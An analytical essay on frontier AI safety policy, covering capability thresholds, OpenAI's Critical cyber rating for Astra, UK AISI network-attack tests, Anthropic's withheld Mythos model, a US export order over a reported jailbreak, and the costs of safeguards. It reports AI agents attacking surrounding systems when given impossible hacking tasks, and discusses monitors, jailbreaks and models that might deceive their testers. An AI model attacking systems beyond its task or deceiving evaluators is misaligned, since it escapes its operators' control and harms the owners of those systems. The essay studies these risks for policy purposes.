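For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to talk it into prohibited hacking. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of such requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems, as its agents had done in July, when given very hard or impossible hacking tasks. When safeguards could not intervene, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56 percent of cases and Astra in none. Customers' agents now run under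 monitoring that can pause or end a task. Only vetted security workers can use more of Astra's hacking ability, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

### A later test of the rating

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published an independent check, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It describes an attack on a simulated company network that the institute built without planting a way in. Experts had reviewed the network's security design. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do.

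GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 runs that finished, and a technical fault ended the twelfth. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rates as Critical, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, failed every time, though the institute thinks it might have succeeded with more time or better prompting. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median effort of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

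The result concerns the second route to a Critical rating, new attack strategies against hardened targets. OpenAI's September evidence was mostly about the first route, finding and exploiting flaws in particular products. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute concluded that its results support the Critical rating and, in particular, show the ability described in the second route. Either route is enough for the rating, so the doubts about "many" systems now matter much less.

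A setup error in the test gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no passwords. The network had automated defences but no security team to notice and respond, and it was smaller than most companies' networks, with no cloud systems or real users. Eleven successes in 11 runs imply a true success rate of at least about 76 percent on this network, with 95 percent confidence. The rate could be very different on a harder network or one with people defending it.

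These limitations leave room for dispute about how hardened the target was, but they don't make it likely that Astra was a false positive, since it had already broken into real, current software in OpenAI's trials. The test also separated the models OpenAI had rated Critical from the one it had rated High. With only three models, that is weak evidence that the threshold is accurate in general, but the test could easily have revealed an error in the ratings and did not.

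### Claude Mythos Preview, a hacking model without a cyber threshold

Four months before OpenAI's announcement about Astra, Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking skill, although no threshold required it to. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected partners that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work.

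In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The card covers hacking in a separate chapter from its assessment of the policy's four dangers. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk from those four remained low. The threshold decisions alone gave no reason to withhold the model.

Outside testing supported Anthropic's concern. The UK's AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its 32-step attack on a weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Under OpenAI's framework, Mythos Preview would almost certainly have been rated at least High. Its unaided attacks on operating systems and browsers resemble the evidence OpenAI later used to rate Astra as Critical.

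Anthropic's policy therefore missed a hazard that the company recognised. This was not a false negative by the definition used here, because Anthropic treated the model as dangerous. But it did so at its own discretion, and a company under more commercial pressure could have followed the same written policy and released the model to everyone. The case is also evidence that a threshold on another skill may not catch a model with dangerous hacking skills. Anthropic's policy had a threshold for automated research, which relies heavily on coding, and the company concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed it.

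The restriction also kept the public from using Mythos Preview for work unrelated to cybersecurity, including software engineering, reasoning and research assistance, where it was a large advance. About two months later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with guardrails. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 automatically sends certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and the copying of models to a weaker model, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) identifies as Claude Opus 4.8. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

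Withholding the whole model had protected against every misuse of its hacking skill, including methods Anthropic hadn't thought of. Rerouting gave most of the benefits back to ordinary users, but it works only as long as nobody can bypass it.

### The US government's order of June 2026

Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to both new models (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign staff (The Standing, *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models*, 2026). Anthropic then switched the models off for every customer, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other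 AI companies to consider whether they needed controls to check their users' nationality.

The government said it acted because it believed someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning to get past its safeguards. The Standing reports that the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the method. If this account is right, the government objected to the failure of a safeguard on a model whose ability was already well known, and did not claim that the models had reached a new level of ability. A developer's capability threshold would not have produced this order, because the thresholds described so far depend on what a model can do, and developers consider the strength of its safeguards at a later step.

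A jailbreak of Fable 5 also does little to explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and only a small group of approved users. Concern about foreign access to a powerful hacking tool would explain why the order covered both models, but that is an inference from its scope.

Commerce withdrew the restrictions in a letter dated June 30. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports 18 days of blocked access. Without details of the jailbreak, it is impossible to judge whether the order was a false alarm. But it cut off customers around the world from both models for any purpose, including the defenders for whom Anthropic had kept Mythos 5 available. Even a crude published trigger would have shown Anthropic and its customers what evidence the government was relying on and what would satisfy it.

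### What the safeguards cost

Most published figures on the burden of these controls come from Astra. Astra very probably has the hazardous capability, so the figures reflect the burden of a correct rating. They also indicate the burden on a developer and its users if the developer gave a harmless model the same rating.

| Cost | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Monitoring inside OpenAI | About 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models |
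| Searching for jailbreaks | At least 200,000 GPU-hours in one part of the automated testing |
| Harmless biology requests refused, outside test | 4.7 percent for Astra, 1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Harmless biology requests refused, OpenAI's test | 2.2 percent for Astra, 1.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Demonstrating that a software flaw is exploitable | Astra completes 2.4 percent of tasks by default, 92 percent with Daybreak Blue |
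| Simulated attacks to test defences | Astra completes 7.4 percent by default, 76.9 percent with Daybreak Blue |
| Delay | Up to 27 days for Astra, about two months for a public version of Mythos |

The monitoring figure means that for every 100 processors running a monitored model, OpenAI needs about 20 more to monitor it, though the overhead varies widely between kinds of work. The figure excludes the monitoring of customers' agents. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for that monitoring but gives no number. The 200,000 GPU-hours for jailbreak testing equal about 23 GPUs running continuously for a year. They cover only the model under attack, so the total including the attacking models was higher.

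It is harder to tell how much the threshold delayed Astra, because OpenAI hasn't published when it would otherwise have released it and was rebuilding its research security after the July attack anyway. The delay after the August announcement was therefore at most 27 days, and the threshold may have caused only part of it.

Even when a developer correctly rates a model as dangerous, its safeguards can block people who mean no harm. In an outside biology test by the nonprofit SecureBio, Astra's safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests they should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose one biology request in 10,000 is dangerous and the test rates hold in ordinary use. Out of a million requests, 100 would be dangerous. Astra's safeguards would stop 83 of these, 17 more than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but they would also refuse about 47,000 harmless requests, 37,000 more than GPT-5.6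 Sol's. The extra refusals could be justified if even one of those 17 dangerous requests would have advanced a weapons project, but they might not be if all 17 came from people with no means of building anything. Real refusal rates are probably lower, because the test requests deal with sensitive biology and most users' questions do not.

In cybersecurity, much of the blocking is deliberate. Defenders often need a working program that exploits a flaw to show that the flaw is serious, and attackers would want the same program. OpenAI blocks nearly all such work by default and relies on checking users' identity and purpose to let defenders through. Daybreak Blue users could complete every task in finding, analysing and patching flaws, so the safeguards barely hindered them in this central part of the job. The safeguards mainly hinder legitimate security workers without access, and at launch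 OpenAI admitted only a small group of testers.

OpenAI warned that its monitors might also slow or stop legitimate work with no obvious connection to security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. In ChatGPT or the company's coding tool, a user can review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. That could be expensive for a business whose agent had been working for hours. OpenAI has not published how often legitimate work is interrupted.

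## Would an aggregate score or a capability profile work better?

An aggregate score is useful for deciding which models need close testing, but it is a poor basis for choosing safeguards. The score may barely change when one dangerous skill improves sharply, and it doesn't show which skill improved. A capability profile does show which skill improved if it covers the dangerous skills, but general-purpose profiles often don't.

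### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. It is the crudest aggregate because it doesn't measure what the model can do. Legislators like it because a developer can calculate it before there is a model to test.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and includes later fine-tuning in the total. Developers above it must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report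 critical safety incidents. Only those whose revenue also exceeds the law's limit must have a safety framework.

Compute tracks ability less well than it used to, partly because developers get more out of each operation every year. Anthropic's example of normal progress is a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in about two years (log 10 / log 3 = 2.1), so increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed compute threshold.

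Three open-weight models show how far this had gone by early 2025. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1-405B. DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to train V3, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per training token (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). It then made R1 from V3 with a little further training. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, Llama scores 129, V3 133 and R1 140. The difference between Llama and V3 is within the margin of error, but R1 is clearly ahead. The EU's compute threshold would have covered Llama, the lowest-scoring of the three, but not R1, the highest-scoring.

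Compute spent after training matters too: a larger token limit alone made models far more capable in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests.

Outsiders also struggle to check the figures. Epoch AI has noted that data on training compute are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. SB 53 allows for some of these problems by requiring California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027.

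*The LLM Mirage* (2026) proposes testing directly for dangerous abilities, using benchmarks for specific steps in making weapons or attacking software. Testers would vary the conditions, for example by giving a model outside simulation tools or running it on ordinary hardware, to see whether dangerous abilities appear without frontier-scale computing. A compute threshold cannot detect such cases because it is based on the assumption that they don't occur.

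### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known aggregate index of model capabilities is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combined 41 benchmarks by June 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method had to handle missing scores, because developers don't run every model on every test. The paper's data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible total.

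The method has four steps:

1. Give each model an unknown capability, C, and each benchmark an unknown difficulty, D, and slope, α. The slope is how sharply scores rise as models improve.
2. Predict each score as 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent.
3. Search for the values of C, D and α that bring the predictions as close as possible to all the real scores at once.
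4. Fix the scale. Adding the same amount to every C and D changes none of the predictions, so the numbers need anchors. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2 on the scale used before the last step. A model with a capability of 2 should score 50 percent, one with 2.5 should score 73 percent, and one with 4 should score 98 percent. Near the top of that range, the benchmark can hardly distinguish between models, but a harder one can. Scores from models tested on both benchmarks show how much harder the second is, which lets the index compare models that have no benchmark in common.

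In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a record score of 174 on its index for Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 169. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a year's gain of 14 points would correspond to tasks about seven times as long.

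An index like this could give a regulator one number that stays useful when a benchmark saturates. It could also show whether overall progress is speeding up, which matters for thresholds on automated research. According to a set of online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic keeps an internal version of such an index with hundreds of mostly private tests.

An aggregate score is awkward to use as a trigger, though, because no value on the scale stands for the ability to do a particular kind of harm. Epoch AI warns that a score is meaningless by itself and that only comparisons between models are informative. Someone would have to use other tests to establish that models become dangerous at, say, 165.

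A model's score can also change after it is first published, because Epoch fits all the data together and repeats the fit as new results arrive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166, but by November the score was 169. A legal threshold of 168 would have started to apply to Astra months after its release, without any change to the model.

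Indexes also disagree with each other. Lee put Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, by 166 to 164. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Fable 5.1 five points ahead on a different index. Which of the two models a law covers could therefore depend on the index it uses.

### Does general ability predict hazardous ability?

An aggregate score can work as a safety trigger only if models with more general ability also have more hazardous ability. The evidence for a strong general factor looks impressive at first. Researchers usually look for this factor with factor analysis or principal component analysis, which reduce many test scores to a few dimensions and calculate how much of the variation between models each explains.

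In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The figure was 79 percent across 12 benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) and 90 percent in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), though the latter covered only 19 models and 5 benchmarks. However, the *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found a single general factor and one that found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

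These percentages probably overstate how well a general score would predict danger in a new frontier model. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a study that mixes old and new models will find high correlations. Mixing large and small models can have the same effect, and according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the main dimension in such data is likely to largely reflect model size. A safety policy usually has to distinguish between frontier models, which are close together in both age and size.

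The loss of predictive power can be large. Suppose general ability and hacking skill have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, so that one explains 81 percent of the variance in the other. If general ability varies only a quarter as much among frontier models as among all models, the correlation among frontier models drops to about 0.46 and the variance explained to 21 percent.

Even when one factor is dominant across many tests, some pairs of skills can be nearly unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge. That figure may rest on as few as five models, so it is weak evidence that the two skills are unrelated. But a biology threshold and a coding threshold would rely on roughly these two kinds of skill, and an average over many tests does not show how closely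 any particular pair is related.

Ho and colleagues found a similar exception in coding. Their single capability number explained an average of 81 percent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but on SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* accounted for general capability and named the largest remaining pattern "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

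Few of these studies include tests of hazardous ability. *Safetywashing* (2024) does, and it compared safety benchmarks with a general capabilities score. Measures of weaponization risk had a significant negative correlation with general capability. The paper treats these measures as safety metrics, which suggests that higher scores mean safer models. If so, more capable models were also more hazardous. This is to be expected, because the tests are written questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, and are in effect difficult science exams. The result is weaker evidence that a general capabilities score would predict how much practical help a model could give in a laboratory.

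The evidence is better for hacking, and it shows both the general trend and departures from it. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch built a separate Cyber ECI with 34 additional benchmarks (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an early version of this index to estimate that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

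On the general index, the same family of models was close to the trend. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos Preview's successor, scored 162.5 in June 2026, compared with the 161.7 expected if scores had risen 14 points a year from GPT-5's. This suggests that hacking skill had advanced faster than general ability, though the comparison is rough because Fable 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview and had guardrails that may have lowered its score slightly.

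Cheaper models can also depart from the pattern. The security start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Recognising a flaw is easier than writing a working attack, and Epoch found Mythos Preview much better than earlier models at writing attacks. But many copies of a cheap model can search for flaws in parallel, even though each copy would get a low general score.

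### Hazards that nobody listed

The main argument for an aggregate score is that it should rise with any ability, including ones nobody thought to test, whereas a single-skill threshold protects only against hazards someone foresaw.

When Mythos Preview turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking in April 2026, Anthropic's policy had no threshold for that skill. Suppose the policy had required a full review whenever a new model beat the company's last reviewed model by 5 points on the general index. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 155 in February and Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, so a model of this family would probably have triggered the review. The rule would have given Anthropic a reason to look for new dangers, but it would not have shown which kinds to look for.

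The reliability of such a rule depends on how strongly the unlisted hazard correlates with general ability. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, compared with 0.79 within the same category. Suppose the hazard correlates at 0.68 with the general score, both are normally distributed, and the most hazardous fifth of models are dangerous. A rule that flagged the top fifth by general score would catch 55 percent of the dangerous models. At a correlation of 0.9, it would catch 75 percent. To catch 95 percent at a correlation of 0.68, it would have to flag about 63 percent of all models.

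An aggregate score can therefore provide some protection against unlisted hazards, but only if it flags many harmless models. That is tolerable if flagged models undergo a few days of broad testing, but requiring full safeguards for all of them would be very burdensome.

### When one skill jumps

The strongest evidence against aggregates is that GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, even though OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and Sol only High. Astra also improved in other areas. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations.

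The Epoch index did rise, from 162 to 166, but the 90 percent interval for GPT-5.6 Sol alone runs from about 159 to 164. A trigger that depended on a four-point gain could easily have missed the largest increase in hacking ability that OpenAI has reported.

The index also can't indicate which safeguard a model needs. The table sets some developers' decisions beside the models' general scores.

| Model | Developer's decision | Epoch index |
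|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stronger protection against weapons misuse, as a precaution | 143 |
| o3, April 2025 | Below High in biology, hacking and self-improvement | 147 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in hacking, as a precaution | 156 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | High in hacking | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in hacking, below High in self-improvement | 166 |

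Within OpenAI's series, the index ranks models in the same order as their cyber ratings, and cutoffs of 156 and 165, chosen in hindsight, would reproduce those ratings. But Anthropic applied its weapons safeguards to a model that scored 143, while OpenAI decided that a model that scored 147 didn't need such safeguards, so no single cutoff would reproduce both decisions. The companies' thresholds and standards of proof differ, so both may have applied their own rules correctly, but an aggregate score could not have settled which decision was right.

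The same problem arises within a single model, since Astra's score of 166 would have to mean "Critical" for hacking and "not yet High" for self-improvement. A policy could set a separate threshold on the index for each hazard, but any model that reached one threshold would also need the safeguards for every lower one, whatever its skills.

A threshold of 156 would also have separated models that Epoch can't reliably tell apart. Of the more than 50 models on its list from January to early August 2026, 13 scored at least 156. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell short by less than 0.2 points, but their scores have margins of error of about two points.

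A high general score can also exaggerate practical ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A developer that used the index to decide when AI could replace its research staff might therefore act too early.

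### Capability profiles

A capability profile prevents a high score on one skill from offsetting a low score on another, but only for the skills it covers. The OECD's AI capability indicators, published in June 2025, have nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and the highest represents the full range of human ability.

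The OECD designed the scales to help governments understand what AI means for work and education. None of them covers hacking or weapons biology, and "manipulation" refers to handling physical objects, not influencing people. A safety policy based on these indicators would have to infer hazardous skills from general ones. Aggregate scores have the same weakness, to a greater degree.

A more suitable profile would measure dangerous skills directly and come with rules for reading the scores together. Nine scales with five levels each give nearly two million possible profiles, so nobody could decide on each one in advance. The rules have to come from an analysis of how harm could happen. The table gives four invented examples, with scores out of 100.

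| Rule | Response |
|---|---|
| Expert biology reaches 70 | Block dangerous requests and verify users who need them |
| Autonomy and stealth both reach 60 | Monitor the model's actions inside the company |
| Any skill rises 15 points more than the average of the others since the last assessment | Test that skill in depth before release |
| System administration reaches 70 but recognition of live systems is below 40 | Require human approval for changes to live systems |

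The first rule is a single-skill threshold and the second is a conjunctive one. The third and fourth need a profile. The third detects a spike before anyone has decided what level is dangerous, so it offers some of the protection against unlisted hazards that aggregates are meant to provide. The fourth applies to a model because of something it *can't* do, which a threshold triggered only by high scores would miss. Each rule also leads to a particular safeguard.

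Epoch's domain scores show how an overall score can hide differences between skills. Lee gives Astra 170 in mathematics, 164 in software engineering and 166 overall. Fable 5.1 scores lower than Astra overall but higher in software engineering, at 167. A developer who looked only at the overall scores would have examined the wrong model first for risks that depend on coding.

Epoch AI scales all these domain scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can't show whether hacking, for example, is improving faster than other abilities over the long run. They can still show a one-off jump. They would therefore suit the third rule in the table but not the first, which needs a fixed level tied to a real ability.

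Profiles are also noisier than aggregates. A score for one domain is based on fewer tests, and comparing two scores combines their errors. If each score has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.8, so a gap smaller than about 5.5 points could easily be due to chance. Astra's mathematics score is only four points above its general score, which is within that range. The developer can reduce the noise by adding tests, but it has to build and renew good tests for every skill in the profile.

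Each extra rule also adds a chance of a false alarm, so the more speculative rules, such as the one about spikes, should trigger only light responses.

### Testing in two stages

A policy can use a general measure to decide which models to test and a specific one to decide on safeguards. The EU and California already do something like this. Compute determines which developers have to assess their models, and the capability tiers or thresholds in those developers' frameworks determine the response.

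Anthropic's 2025 policy had a more elaborate first stage. A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had one. There were two ways to qualify:

- It performed at least four times better in "effective compute" on automated tests in relevant domains. Effective compute combines the operations used in training with improvements in algorithms. A fourfold increase meant an improvement equal to training the old model with four times as much computing power.
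- Six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment. If none of these applied, the model needed no further testing.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that its six-month rule would usually have triggered an assessment before a fourfold increase in effective compute did. In its later example of normal progress, effective scale grows ninefold a year, so a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months (log 4 / log 9 = 0.63 years). The fourfold increase would have come first only when progress was unusually fast, which is when an early assessment is most valuable. Anthropic also admitted that effective compute was an open research problem. It planned to calculate it from tests in areas such as coding and science, chosen for their relevance to its thresholds, so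 the measure already depended partly on specific capabilities.

Google uses its first stage mainly for updates, because every new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release, except perhaps a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. Google weighs an updated model's size, general benchmark results and similar factors in what it calls "material capability change assessments". It repeats the full assessment if the new version has meaningfully new or better capabilities *and* the change could undermine the earlier case that the risks were acceptable. It may run light versions of its specific tests to decide. It may also apply the procedure to models that aren't at the frontier, which helps with low-compute or specialised models that a compute threshold would miss.

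Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, most clearly separates screening models from setting safeguards. The company uses general benchmarks, in areas such as reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, as "leading indicators". Models that score high enough get deeper tests for advanced autonomy and for help with weapons and offensive hacking, and those results determine the safeguards.

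In every such design, the second stage can't catch a hazardous model that the first stage has cleared. If a general screen sends 95 percent of hazardous models on to specific tests, and those tests detect 90 percent of them, the policy catches about 86 percent overall. With a correlation of 0.68, the screen would also have to send 63 percent of all models for full testing, so it would save little more than a third of the work. A developer with a handful of new frontier models a year would be safer testing them all. Screening is more useful to a government institute with dozens of models to assess from many companies, and to a developer deciding whether to fully test frequent small updates.

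A general screen is also most likely to fail on small updates. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.2 scored 153 on the Epoch index and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 156, a gain within the margin of error. Yet GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model with a High cyber rating. OpenAI might have released it without the tests that led to that rating if it had used a screen based on the general score.

Including a few cheap tests of each hazard in the first stage would reduce this danger. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, does this by starting with public benchmarks, such as LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio for biology and Cybench for hacking. In-depth tests follow, including whether a model can break into secured targets in a safe environment. The reviewers gave the framework only 10 percent for quantitative thresholds because it didn't specify what scores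 would lead to safeguards.

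## Should safety arguments or risk estimates replace fixed thresholds?

Risk estimates can help a developer decide where to set a threshold, and written safety arguments can cover safeguards and users as well as the model's skill. Neither is ready to replace thresholds, because the estimates depend on figures nobody knows well and developers still mostly judge their own safety arguments.

Every trigger discussed so far is based on what a model can do. The objection is that the danger also depends on who uses the model, what it has access to and how well its safeguards work. Anthropic disclosed an example in August 2026. Its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026). Switching off a filter raises the risk without changing the model's skill, so neither a single-skill trigger nor an aggregate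 one would have detected the gap.

### From a tolerated risk to a capability level

Koessler and colleagues propose starting from risk thresholds, which limit how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Other industries routinely use such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For a UK nuclear plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

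A developer or regulator can derive a capability threshold from such a risk limit. Analysts build a risk model, which traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

Suppose a regulator tolerates an added risk of 1 in 1,000 per year that an AI model leads to a biological attack with mass casualties (all the figures here are invented). Five groups a year attempt such an attack. Each has a 1 percent chance of completing every step except one that needs an expert, and without AI it has a 1 percent chance of completing that step too. For small probabilities, the added risk is roughly:

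Added yearly risk = groups per year × chance of the other steps × rise in the chance of the expert step

Since 0.001 = 5 × 0.01 × 0.02, the largest tolerable rise is 2 percentage points. The threshold is therefore the level of ability that would raise a group's chance of completing the expert step from 1 to 3 percent. The developer would need trials with volunteers to find which test score corresponds to that level.

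| Groups per year | Share of groups that safeguards stop | Highest tolerable chance at the expert step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 3% |
| 5 | 90% | 21% |
| 50 | None | 1.2% |
| 50 | 90% | 3% |
| One every two years | None | 21% |

A model with good safeguards can be much more capable and still stay within the same risk limit. But a tenfold error in the estimated number of attackers would shift the capability threshold just as much as those safeguards do, and nobody can estimate that number to within a factor of ten.

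Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. Agreeing on a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to justify accepting more risk later, but having to stay below the limit gives the company an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds help set capability thresholds but not determine them alone, and that developers rely mainly on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. Setting a risk limit means weighing harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards, and they regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to do this.

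By 2026, researchers had made more progress on the structure of risk models, such as chains of events and formulas for expected harm, than on the numbers to put in them. Anthropic says on its website that its risk reports "quantify risk", but its *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claims about misalignment in terms such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 10,000, so readers can't tell from the term whether the risk is within a limit of 1 in 1,000.

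### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic has gone further than other developers in replacing fixed thresholds with written arguments. It still described its 2025 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's analysis, this implied that the company would pause if it couldn't provide those safeguards.

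The promise had an exception from the first version, under which Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception so that Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

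Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, removed the language that implied a pause, partly because, it said, thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

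Automated research raised a similar problem. When Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing a junior researcher, it admitted that its assessment was more subjective than it would like. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were getting harder to measure.

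The old policy had still worked when the evidence was ambiguous. In May 2025, Anthropic had doubts about biology capabilities but applied the safeguards anyway, and it found the burden reasonable. But the higher thresholds would have required protection against states, and RAND had described its top security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, though it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

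The new policy has four main parts:

- **Risk Reports.** Each one assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, explains why the benefits justify it, and records where the company departed from the practices it had described.
- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap** of public goals. Anthropic grades its own progress and can change the goals.
- **Industry-wide recommendations.** At each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations alone.
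- **Conditional commitments about competitors.** Anthropic will delay its models if it has a clear lead and cannot yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can show this and its own protections are weaker than theirs.

The roadmap has had some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters nearly three months ahead of its target date. Anthropic judged the result itself by comparing the system with outside participants in its reward programme.

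The August Risk Report shows what a written safety argument can look like. Its section on misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is the sort of claim a capability threshold tests. Others are that hidden, severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that existing measures are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if such misalignment exists.

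A safety argument with several layers can be stronger than any one of its claims, but the layers can fail together. For example, a model that could deceive its testers might undermine the evidence for several claims at once. Anthropic acknowledges this danger and recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the work behind risk assessments.

### The defence and the criticism

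Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, had also written the Carnegie Endowment's primer on if-then commitments. His main argument for the change was that the old policy discouraged honest assessment. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop, so its staff were under pressure to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. Karnofsky didn't think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

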